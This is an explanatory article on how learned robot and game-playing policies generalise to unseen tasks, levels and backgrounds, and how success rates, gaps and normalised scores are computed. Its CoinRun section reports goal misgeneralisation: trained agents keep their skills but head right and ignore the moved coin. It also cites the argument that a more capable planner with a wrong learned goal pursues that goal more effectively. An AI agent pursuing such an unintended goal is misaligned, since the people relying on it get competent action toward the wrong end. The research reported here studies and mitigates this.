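# How well learned policies cope with unseen tasks, backgrounds and environments, and how the gains are measured

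## What counts as unseen, and how success is counted

A learned policy is a function, trained rather than hand-programmed, that turns observations into actions. The observation may be a frame of a video game or an image from a robot's camera, and many robot policies also take an instruction in plain words. Generalisation is how well a policy succeeds in conditions that differ from those of its training. For a long time, much of the field did not measure it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that popular benchmarks tested a policy in exactly the environment where it had trained, and that the resulting policies often did badly when that environment was slightly adjusted. Robotics has since moved to harder tests but lacks a common standard, and *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*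 (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) calls the measurement of generalisation "the Wild West of modern robotics".

### From one run to a success rate

A robot arm at a sink is given the instruction "put carrot on plate", one of the tasks that Gao and colleagues used. At each step the policy receives a camera image and the instruction, and outputs a small motion of the gripper. The arm moves, and the cycle repeats with a new image. One run from the starting layout to the end is called an episode, or trial. Gao and colleagues ended an episode when the robot succeeded, when it reached a dangerous or irrecoverable state, or after 100 steps.

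Each episode either succeeds or fails, and the success rate is the fraction that succeed. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a paper on training robots with a reward supplied by a video-language model, follows a common convention in which an episode succeeds if the goal condition holds at any step before the time limit. Under that rule, a robot that puts a carrot on a plate as instructed and then knocks it off has still succeeded. Its evaluations typically use 20 episodes per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot. With only 10 episodes, a single outcome changes the success rate by ten percentage points, so chance alone can shift the result considerably.

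On a physical robot, somebody also has to judge whether the goal condition holds. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink. It emptied the cup, hesitated, put the cup on the table and tipped it over. Two scored the run a failure and the third a success. The paper recommends writing the success criterion beforehand, in enough detail to settle such cases, and having someone who did not write it do the scoring.

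Even a well-defined success rate doesn't show how much of the task a policy completed in its failed runs. In the same group's pancake task, one policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs (17%), yet it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. Nearly all its failures came at the next step, lifting the pancake off the pan.

### Two ways to train a policy

In imitation learning, people or a planning program record demonstrations, which are sequences of observations, each paired with the action the demonstrator took. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the difference between its action and the recorded one, summed over every step of every demonstration. Imitation learning is usually the last stage of training for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a model that has already learned from images and text. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) describes the typical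 recipe as pretrained vision-language representations plus supervised learning from robot demonstrations. When imitation learning adapts an already trained model, researchers call it supervised fine-tuning.

In imitation learning, a small error takes the arm to a position that no demonstration passed through, where the next error is likely to be larger. In the worst case, the total shortfall in performance grows with the square of the task's length.

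Reinforcement learning does not need examples of the right action. The policy acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes behaviour that leads to higher reward more likely. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated arm a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1.0 for placing it where the instruction required.

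Liu and colleagues also compared imitation and reinforcement learning on the same model, the open-source VLA OpenVLA. Both versions were trained with 16 table appearances and 16 objects, then tested with new tables, new objects and new starting positions. The imitation version had stopped improving at roughly 16,000 demonstrations. Reinforcement learning matched it under training conditions and did noticeably better with unseen objects, with a larger advantage when positions changed. On new tables and textures the two were about equal. Liu and colleagues think reinforcement learning did better because trial and error took the gripper across a wide workspace, while the demonstrations clustered along the paths of a motion planner. That explanation is plausible, though the experiment covers only pick-and-place in simulation, and human demonstrators would have varied more than a planner does.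 Since reinforcement learning generalised better to only two of the three kinds of change, the kinds need separate names.

### New backgrounds, new environments, new tasks

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, provide a compact notation. A task is a triple

T = (l, e, G)

where l is the instruction, e the environment and G a success test that returns 1 or 0 for any state of the world. The environment has three parts of its own,

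e = (W, O, R₀)

where W is the visual context, O the set of objects the robot can interact with, and R₀ their starting layout. A policy's true score on T is the probability that G returns 1 at some step within the time limit, and the success rate over a number of episodes estimates that probability.

For the carrot, l is "put carrot on plate", W includes the colour of the sink, O contains the carrot and the plate, R₀ says where they lie, and G checks whether the carrot is on the plate. Three kinds of novelty then come apart:

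| Kind of novelty | What changes | What stays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background | W | l, O, R₀, G | Same carrot and plate in the same spots, sink of another colour |
| New environment | W, O and R₀ | l, G | Another kitchen, with its own carrot, plate and layout |
| New task | l and G | possibly all of e | "Put carrot in sink", in the original scene |

Published labels do not follow this table consistently. Zhou and colleagues themselves use "environment perturbation" for a change to W alone, which the table calls a new background. LIBERO, the benchmark they extend, changes even less in its standard form, which reuses the training tasks with slightly shifted layouts. Google Research's *RT-1* (2022), which introduced an early large robot policy, classed a whole new kitchen under "backgrounds". Its "unseen tasks" combined skills and objects that had each appeared in training, but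 never together.

Many changes fit none of the three rows. Moving the carrot alters only R₀. Rephrasing the instruction alters l but not G, so the task is not new in any useful sense. Gao and colleagues cover such cases with a finer scheme of 22 types of change, grouped by their effect on the policy's inputs and outputs. A change is visual if the first camera images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. One change can be several of these at once. Changing the sink's colour is only visual, moving the carrot is both visual and behavioural, and making the carrot heavier without altering its appearance is only behavioural.

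The behavioural category matters because a policy can cope with a recoloured sink by ignoring the colour, but it has to move differently to reach a moved carrot. In 885 trials on a real robot with three open VLAs, Gao and colleagues found that purely visual changes generally did less harm than changes demanding new motions, with camera viewpoint as the exception. They also checked whether a model that did well on one type of change did well on others in the same category. The average correlation was 0.84 for visual changes but −0.07 for semantic ones, so a good score on rephrased instructions, for example, did not predict a good score on references to an object's colour. These correlations are based on few models, but the semantic figure is a reason not to treat "language generalisation" as one ability.

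Sometimes the scene changes unintentionally between tests. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy from four fixed starting layouts, and it succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the lab, they tested it again from the same layouts, and it failed in all 8 runs. The shirt and its position matched the earlier tests, so the cause was presumably something they had not thought to control.

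### Inside the training range, outside it, and new combinations

Kirk and colleagues use a family of environments, each identified by a context c, to describe how far the parts of a task have changed, not just which ones. The context may be a single number used to generate a game level, or a list of settings such as table height, lighting and friction. It stays fixed during an episode and determines everything about the environment except which actions are available. Training uses one set of contexts and testing another, and the choice of test set is called the generalisation split. The test is zero-shot if the policy has had no training in the test contexts and no data from them.

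Test contexts can relate to training contexts in three ways. They may be new samples from the same range, as when a policy trains on hundreds of randomly generated levels and then plays others from the same generator. These levels are unseen but in-distribution, and a policy can still fail on them if it has memorised its training levels. Test contexts may also take values outside the training range, which is extrapolation, one form of out-of-distribution test. Finally, they may combine familiar values in new ways.

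Kirk and colleagues illustrate the difference with friction and gravity. Suppose that in training either friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 1 lies inside the training range. A test with friction 0.5 and gravity 0.5 combines values that appeared only separately in training, which they call combinatorial interpolation. This is harder than it looks, because the two quantities never varied together in training. A test with friction 1.1 and gravity 1.5 is extrapolation in both quantities.

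They also propose an order of difficulty. Interpolating along a scale, such as to a table height between two familiar heights, should be easiest. Next come new combinations involving unordered factors, such as object type, where no value lies between two others. Extrapolating along a scale is harder, and a wholly new value of an unordered factor is hardest. This ranking rests more on argument than on measurement, but the reasoning for the hardest case is hard to dispute. A policy can't learn from its training data how to handle a value unlike any in that data, so success has to come from some kind of prior knowledge.

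### Unseen relative to which data

For VLAs, much of that prior knowledge comes from pretraining on images and text, which makes "unseen" ambiguous. A toy dinosaur, for example, may be missing from every robot demonstration but still appear in thousands of web photographs. When Google DeepMind (2023) announced the VLA RT-2, it described tests with objects, backgrounds and environments previously unseen "by the robot", which required the model to draw on its vision-language pretraining.

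Image recognition gives a cleaner measurement of how much this matters. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web, had seemed to generalise remarkably well from photographs to sketches and paintings. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier to separate photographs from such renditions in a web dataset of about 200 million images, of the kind used to train CLIP. At least 7.9% of the images, or about 16 million, were renditions. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test images from the training set and found that CLIP still did well, but millions of other sketches and paintings remained, so these styles were not unseen. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did markedly worse on renditions.

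The same test images can count as unseen in different ways, depending on the training set. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) keeps the test images fixed and varies CLIP's training data. If the training data leaves out a whole visual style, such as sketches, then sketches of dogs test an unseen domain. If it includes photographs of dogs and sketches of other things, the same dog sketches test a new combination of style and subject.

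Nobody can search all of a robot's pretraining data to check whether each mug or tablecloth in a test is new. Gao and colleagues therefore measure novelty relative to a base task. They record 10 or 50 demonstrations of it in the test scene, train on those together with a larger robot dataset, and then change one thing at a time. This establishes what differs from the demonstrations, but not whether the changed object appeared elsewhere in the training data, so a good score may reflect earlier training on that object.

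### Five numbers

Two of the usual figures compare one policy under two conditions, and three compare two policies under the same condition. All success rates in the formulas are percentages. The baseline is the policy an improvement is measured against, or that policy's score.

| Number | Formula |
|---|---|
| Generalisation gap, in points | success in training-like conditions − success in unseen ones |
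| Share retained | success in unseen conditions ÷ success in training-like ones |
| Gain in points | new success rate − baseline rate |
| Relative gain | (new rate − baseline rate) ÷ baseline rate |
| Reduction in failures | (new rate − baseline rate) ÷ (100 − baseline rate) |

Suppose a baseline policy puts a carrot on a plate in 20% of episodes in an unfamiliar kitchen, and a new policy does so in 30%. This improvement can be reported as a gain of 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 50% (10 ÷ 20), or a 12.5% reduction in failures (10 ÷ 80), since failures fall from 80% to 70% of episodes.

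Real-robot scores from *RT-2* (2023) illustrate all five measures. The larger version of RT-2 succeeded in 91% of trials on seen tasks and averaged 62% across unseen objects, backgrounds and environments. The gap was 29 points, and RT-2 retained 68% of its success. Its predecessor, RT-1, scored 92% and 32%, so its gap was 60 points and it retained 35%. RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on seen tasks, but in the unseen conditions it gained 30 points, which is a relative gain of 94% and a 44% reduction in failures.

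The gap can mislead on its own. The same version of RT-2 scored 96% on the easier set of unseen backgrounds, five points above its score on seen tasks. An unfamiliar background is unlikely to help a robot, so either those trials were easier in some other way or the difference is noise. Kirk and colleagues add that a policy acting at random tends to have a gap of zero, since it does equally badly everywhere. They recommend judging a policy first by its success in the test conditions and using the gap as a supplement.

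Authors also report these quantities under other names. Liu and colleagues give a "relative performance drop", which is the out-of-distribution success rate minus the in-distribution rate, all divided by the in-distribution rate. This equals the share of success retained minus one, so a policy that keeps 68% of its success has a drop of −32%. Elsewhere they write that reinforcement learning did 42.6% better than imitation on unseen objects and tables, which could mean percentage points or a relative gain.

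## Video-game levels the agent has never played

Video games let researchers test a policy in thousands of new conditions at almost no cost, which no robot laboratory can do. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call a policy that plays such a game an agent. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game to measure how much agents overfit, meaning how much worse they play new levels than the levels they trained on.

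CoinRun is a simple platformer. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. An episode ends when the character hits an obstacle, reaches the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. The coin brings the only reward, so the agent gets no partial credit for a level.

A program called a generator builds each level from a whole number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. There are 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion, so an experimenter can train the agent on a fixed list of levels and then test it zero-shot on others, which are unseen but in-distribution.

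### How many levels it takes

Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of eight sizes, from 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on an unlimited supply of levels. Every agent played for 256 million time steps. The team repeated the experiment five times with new training sets and scored each trained agent over 10,000 episodes. They also compared two image-processing networks, the three-layer Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

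| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two-thirds of new ones, a gap of 33 points. The deeper network had almost closed its gap with 4,000 training levels. The smaller network still had a gap of 12 points with 4,000 levels and needed 16,000 to reduce it to under 2. About 10 points of that network's 31-point reduction came from a lower score on the training levels, so the reduction overstates how much it improved on new levels.

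Agents need more training levels to generalize in harder games. In a maze game where the agent saw only the squares around it, training on 16,000 mazes still left a 12-point gap between performance on training mazes and unseen ones. The gap disappeared only at about 128,000 training mazes.

A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Their benchmark, Procgen, includes CoinRun as well as a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese and a game in which a fish grows by eating smaller fish. In every game, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions. The generator varies the backgrounds, layout and objects from level to level, but the goal of each game stays fixed.

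Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between scores on training levels and unseen levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, the score on the training levels also began to rise once the set was large enough, whereas in supervised learning a larger training set is usually harder to fit. The researchers suggest that a larger set of levels acts as an accidental curriculum, because skills the agent learns on some levels help it with others.

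Another experiment shows how misleading a training score can be. Agents played one fixed sequence of levels instead of randomly drawn ones, and reached each level only by completing the one before, roughly as in classic Atari benchmarks. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but when the levels came in a shuffled order at test time, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

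Repeating this series of training runs, with a separate run for each training-set size in every game, takes too much computation for routine use. The standard protocol therefore fixes a single size, 500 levels at the hard setting or 200 at the easy one. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because it lies near the point where generalisation begins to appear, so a modest Procgen score is partly a result of the deliberate shortage of levels. The 200-level version remains in use, for instance in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). However, the final Procgen scores in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) do not measure generalisation, because they come from the same 200 levels on which the agents trained.

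### The zero point of a normalised score

Returns in the 16 games run on different scales, so Cobbe and colleagues convert each return R to a normalised score before averaging:

R_norm = (R − R_min) ÷ (R_max − R_min)

R_max is the best achievable return or an estimate of it. R_min is roughly the return of a policy trained with its view of the game blanked out. In CoinRun, reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, so R_max is 10. R_min is 5, because a policy that can't see the game can still reach the coin in about half the levels, presumably by running right and jumping.

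The choice of R_min strongly affects any claim that one method is "x% better" than another. Suppose a baseline solves 60% of CoinRun levels, for a return of 6, and a new method solves 70%, for a return of 7. The percentage gain depends on whether returns are measured from zero, from the official R_min, or from the return of random play, which Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured at 3.28.

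| Zero point | Baseline | New method | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw return) | 6 | 7 | 17% |
| 3.28 (random play) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 37% |
| 5 (official R_min) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 100% |

The same ten extra levels in every hundred can thus count as a 17% improvement or as a doubling. In any single game R_max cancels out, and the relative gain is

(R_new − R_base) ÷ (R_base − R_min)

so the percentage grows without limit as the baseline approaches R_min. R_max matters only once scores are averages over several games, because it sets how much a point in one game counts against a point in another.

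Some papers instead divide by the baseline's own return. This is equivalent to setting R_min to zero, and it gives great weight to games where the baseline scores close to zero.

### Three ways to raise the test score

**Data augmentation** alters training images without changing what the right action should be, for example by cropping, recolouring or covering part of the image. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that simply feeding altered images to PPO invalidates the ratio it uses to weight each recorded action. This ratio is the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. If the numerator is computed from an altered image and the denominator from the original, the ratio no longer measures how far the policy has moved, and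 it can become arbitrarily large.

Their method, DrAC, computes the usual PPO objective on the original images and subtracts two penalties:

J_DrAC = J_PPO − α(G_π + G_V)

G_π measures how much the policy's action probabilities change when the image is altered, G_V measures the change in predicted future reward, and α sets the weight of both. Some alterations do harm in some games. Mirroring the image, for example, swaps left and right. One version of the method therefore tries eight kinds of alteration during training and favours those that have recently brought higher returns.

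That version's test return averaged 139.7% of PPO's over the 16 games. The median was only 118.5%, so a few games with large gains pulled the average up. The average on training levels also rose, to 118.9%, so part of the improvement came from better learning in general. The penalties added less than the augmentation did. With the best alteration for each game, augmentation alone reached 131.3%, and the penalties raised this to 138.1%, a difference small enough for the choice of random seeds to matter.

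**Regularisation** makes it harder for the agent to memorise its training levels, for example by penalising large network weights or by switching off a random share of units during training (dropout). In the 2018 CoinRun experiments, with 500 training levels, both techniques narrowed the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones, though dropout had a smaller effect. Replacing some of the agent's chosen actions with random ones improved generalisation more than either technique.

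IBAC-SNI, a 2019 method that regularises by injecting noise into the network, has a weaker record on Procgen. When Raileanu and colleagues ran it, its average test return was 102.9% of PPO's, but its median was 86.2%, so the average hides that it did worse than plain PPO in at least half of the games. Raileanu and colleagues had a rival method, though, and may not have tuned IBAC-SNI as carefully as its inventors would.

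**Separate value and policy networks** address a more specific cause of overfitting. PPO trains a policy to choose actions and a value function to predict future reward, and the two usually share one image-processing network. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with two levels of Ninja, a platform game that gives a reward of 10 at the end. On both opening screens the best action is to move right, but a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. Each step of delay slightly reduces the value of the reward, so with a discount factor of 0.999, common on Procgen, the two opening screens have values of 9.76 and 9.51.

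The parts of the opening screen that matter for play don't show how long the level is. To predict the two levels' values correctly, the network has to memorise something incidental, such as a black background in one level and a blue one in the other. The policy uses the same features, so it also comes to depend on backgrounds.

Earlier attempts to train separate policy and value networks learned hardly anything, because the policy's own training signal is sparse and noisy, and in a shared network the value function supplies the useful features. Raileanu and Fergus keep the networks separate but train the policy network to predict the advantage too, which is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average. The advantage depends much less on the length of the level than the value does. Their method, DAAC, raised the test return from PPO's 3.7 to 17.8 in BigFish, the fish-eating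 game, but only from 26.2 to 28.6 in FruitBot, where a robot collects fruit. The BigFish return is 481% of PPO's, which alone would raise a 16-game average of these percentages by 24 points.

### Scores below random play

A Procgen policy outputs a probability for each of the 15 actions, and a tester can draw an action at random according to those probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari, an independent researcher, showed in 2026 that this choice can reverse a result. Keshari trained 48 agents on eight of the games, with 200 levels each, then scored every agent on new levels under both rules and compared the scores with those of random play.

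In Miner, a digging game, random play scored 1.17. The trained agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action, which was worse than random play in all six runs. Keshari suggests that an agent without any randomness can get stuck repeating a failing move, though the experiments did not isolate that cause. In FruitBot, always taking the most probable action scored better than sampling, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one method to the other.

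In Heist, the agent collects keys to reach a gem. On new levels, trained agents achieved a return of 2.88, no better than the 3.15 from random play. Longer training raised their return on the training levels to 6.94, about twice that of random play, but did not improve it on new levels.

Most of Keshari's agents trained for 8 million steps, about a third of the 25 million recommended at the easy setting. Longer training often sharpens a policy's preferences, and the two rules then agree more closely. Earlier papers also appear to have all used the same rule. Keshari inspected the code of twelve Procgen projects, and all eleven that tested on held-out levels sampled actions from the policy for agents of this type, though nine did not specify this in their test code. Comparisons among these papers may well stand, but few readers could have known which rule produced a score.

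### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of every training and test level, so an agent that looks for the coin and one that simply heads right will get the same score, even on unseen levels. To tell the two apart, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random spot that the agent could reach.

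The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. They contrast it with a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. A shortage of training levels is an unlikely explanation, since 100,000 is ten times the largest number that Cobbe and colleagues needed to close the gap on Procgen.

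"Heads right" is one interpretation of the agent's behaviour. The coin was always next to a wall in training, so the agent might instead have learned to seek the wall. The team tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and continued through it to the right every time. The value function had learned something different from the policy. Its predictions were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The coin still had some effect on the agent, which missed it less often than a policy would if the coin were invisible and could only be hit by accident.

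Langosco and colleagues formally separate the two kinds of failure by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of τ if something pursuing an unknown goal produced it, and p_dev(τ) its probability if an arbitrary fixed rule did. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward at test is low while, on average, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, they constructed trajectories that led straight to the goal's old location and calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-seeker had produced them. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and wandered when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the diagnosis relies on watching the agent and on tests like the permeable wall.

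In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Even a person could not have told from this training whether the goal was defined by colour or shape. When the test maze contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape.

An ordinary generalisation score cannot reveal any of this, because the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels and share their regularity. A better algorithm may not help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead with a model of its environment but has learned a biased idea of what is rewarding. Improving the model would reduce incompetent behaviour in new conditions but make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal.

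### Breaking the link in training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin far more often at test, and higher percentages helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the original experiment and then trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level. This was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level at test.

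The problem was harder to fix in a maze version of the experiment. During training, the cheese lay somewhere in a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large. It is therefore hard to predict how much variety a game needs. The remedy also requires someone to have noticed the misleading pattern, and once training includes random coin positions, a test with moved coins is no longer out-of-distribution in that respect.

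The agent in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) went back for the coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck. It had kept learning on the test levels, without reward but with one bit of extra information about the goal, so the result was not zero-shot.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training a policy to minimise its worst-case regret across levels, where regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the policy's return. Ordinary training maximises average return, so a policy loses little by pursuing the wrong goal if the levels that expose the mistake are rare. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In generated grid worlds, methods that chose training levels by regret were more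 robust than random sampling, although they did not always find a policy that minimises worst-case regret. These methods also need a generator that can produce levels that expose the mistake. The standard CoinRun generator cannot, because it puts every coin at the end of the level.

### What a seed hides

Kirk and colleagues object to benchmarks that rely on procedural generation alone. A single seed determines everything about a level, and neighbouring seeds produce unrelated levels, so the experimenter controls little beyond the number of training levels. If an agent fails on new levels, the score doesn't show whether the layout, the colours or the enemies caused the failure. Checking whether a test level combines familiar elements in a new way also takes considerable work. The coin experiment supports their objection, because no choice of seeds could have exposed the agent's preference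 for heading right. Langosco and colleagues had to rewrite part of the game to find it.

However, nobody could design thousands of sufficiently different levels by hand, and without that variety agents memorise the levels, as the fixed-sequence experiment showed. *DiscoGen* (2026) credits procedural generation with producing agents that generalise over a whole distribution of levels instead of fitting the ones they have seen. A generator can also vary features that no experimenter would have thought of. Procgen was largely meant for ranking general-purpose algorithms, and for that a broad mixture of changes is arguably a better test than a few chosen ones.

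Kirk and colleagues accept that generators are necessary and recommend combining them with settings the experimenter controls. Obstacle Tower, a 3D game, generates its floor layouts but lets the experimenter choose the visual appearance. MiniHack, a toolkit for building dungeon levels, lets the experimenter specify as much of a level as the question requires and fills in the rest at random. In CoinRun, a setting for the coin's position would be enough to distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that runs to the right.

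## Changing only the background

The CoinRun test moved the coin and left the rest of the level unchanged. Researchers can change the background of a photograph with equal control by using software to cut out an object and paste it onto another scene. They first isolated the effect of backgrounds in image classifiers, which aren't policies because they take no actions, but robot policies process their camera images with similar networks.

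### Objects pasted onto other scenes

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and fish. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They then cut out the objects and placed them on new backgrounds. In Mixed-Same, the background comes from an image of the same class, so an insect might appear on a leaf from another insect's photograph. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a randomly chosen class, so it doesn't help identify the object. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

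The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, after two kinds of training.

| Training images | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nine classes only | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |

Mixed-Same is needed because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which themselves lower accuracy. In the first row, pasting onto a suitable background lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, and using an unsuitable background lowered it by another 14.3. If Mixed-Rand were compared directly with the original photographs, the whole 20.7-point drop would seem to come from the background.

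The network in the second row, trained on all of ImageNet, has a gap less than half as large as the first network's, mainly because it did worse when the background matched. As Xiao and colleagues conclude, it relied less on the background, but that brought almost no extra accuracy on random, misleading backgrounds.

Backgrounds alone carry a lot of information. Networks trained only on images with the object removed classified 40–50% of test images correctly, against 11% for random guessing. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects at least one made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case over many backgrounds, so it is a poor guide to how often a random one causes an error. The most effective insect background made the classifier label up to 52% of other objects as insects.

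They also report that a classifier needed the background to get about 35% of test images right. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from comparing untouched photographs with pasted ones and so includes errors caused by the pasting itself.

Xiao and colleagues varied the size of the training set from a quarter of ImageNet-9 to four times its size. Larger training sets raised overall accuracy but hardly changed the background gap. In Procgen, by contrast, more training levels closed the gap between familiar and new levels. The results probably differ because extra photographs from the same source repeat the same pairings of object and background, so the network can keep relying on those pairings.

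Training on Mixed-Rand images breaks those pairings. It raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs. Some loss is expected because the background is often a useful clue, which people also rely on, especially when an object is blurred or distorted.

Newer classifiers had become better at using foregrounds and less easily misled by backgrounds, but they had also become better at classifying backgrounds alone. Effective robustness measures how much better they cope with changed backgrounds than their ordinary accuracy would predict, and it must be calculated separately.

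Removing the background altogether can also affect the result. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 recognised an insect in the original photograph but not on plain black. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a paper on object recognition, uses three kinds of background for its object-only images: black, white and random noise with roughly the frequency pattern of natural images. Using several reduces the chance that a quirk of one background determines the result.

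### The group that an average hides

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, deliberately created a strong link between object and background in their Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water or land. The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

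A ResNet-50 pretrained on other images reached 100% accuracy on the Waterbirds training set and an average of 97.3% on the test set. Sagawa and colleagues also measured test accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of bird and background. The lowest of the four, called the worst-group accuracy, was 60.0%. Guessing at random between the two kinds of bird would score about 50%.

The next table shows how the 60% and the 97.3% can both be true. Those two figures are measured, but the other three accuracies are invented to fit them. The example also assumes that the rarest group had the lowest accuracy.

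| Group | Approximate share of training images | Accuracy | Contribution to the average, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 99% | 72.3 |
| Waterbird on water | 22% | 96% | 21.1 |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 82% | 3.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 60% | 0.6 |
| **Weighted average** | | | **97.3** |

If the classifier had misclassified every waterbird on land, the average would have fallen by only 0.6 points. Weighting all four groups equally would have given an average of 84%.

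The test set has as many waterbirds on land as on water, and likewise for landbirds, because the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. For the average, however, Sagawa and colleagues chose to weight each group by its share of the training data. The 97.3% therefore describes accuracy when most birds appear against their usual backgrounds.

The same experiments produced a real case more extreme than the invented one. When training stopped after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. The classifier was evidently relying on the background, which gives the right answer for 95% of the birds.

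Ordinary training minimises the average error over all images. Sagawa and colleagues instead used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of E_g[loss(θ)]

Here θ is the network's weights and E_g is the average over group g. With standard settings, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but did not change it on a dataset of celebrity faces. The networks were large enough to fit every training image, so no group had any training error left to reduce.

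The method worked much better with regularisation strong enough to prevent such a perfect fit. With a heavy penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy was 96.6%. Under ordinary training, the same penalty lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.3%. A network that can't fit every training image fails on the rare ones first, unless the training objective accounts for them.

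Group DRO requires a group label for each training image, so somebody must already have suspected that the background might matter and labelled it, much as somebody had to notice where CoinRun put its coins. Computing a worst-group score requires the same foresight about the test set. The score is just as useful for evaluating a policy. A robot that always succeeds on nine worktops and always fails on a tenth has an average success rate of 90% across the ten, but a worst-group success rate of zero.

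### Video behind a simulated body

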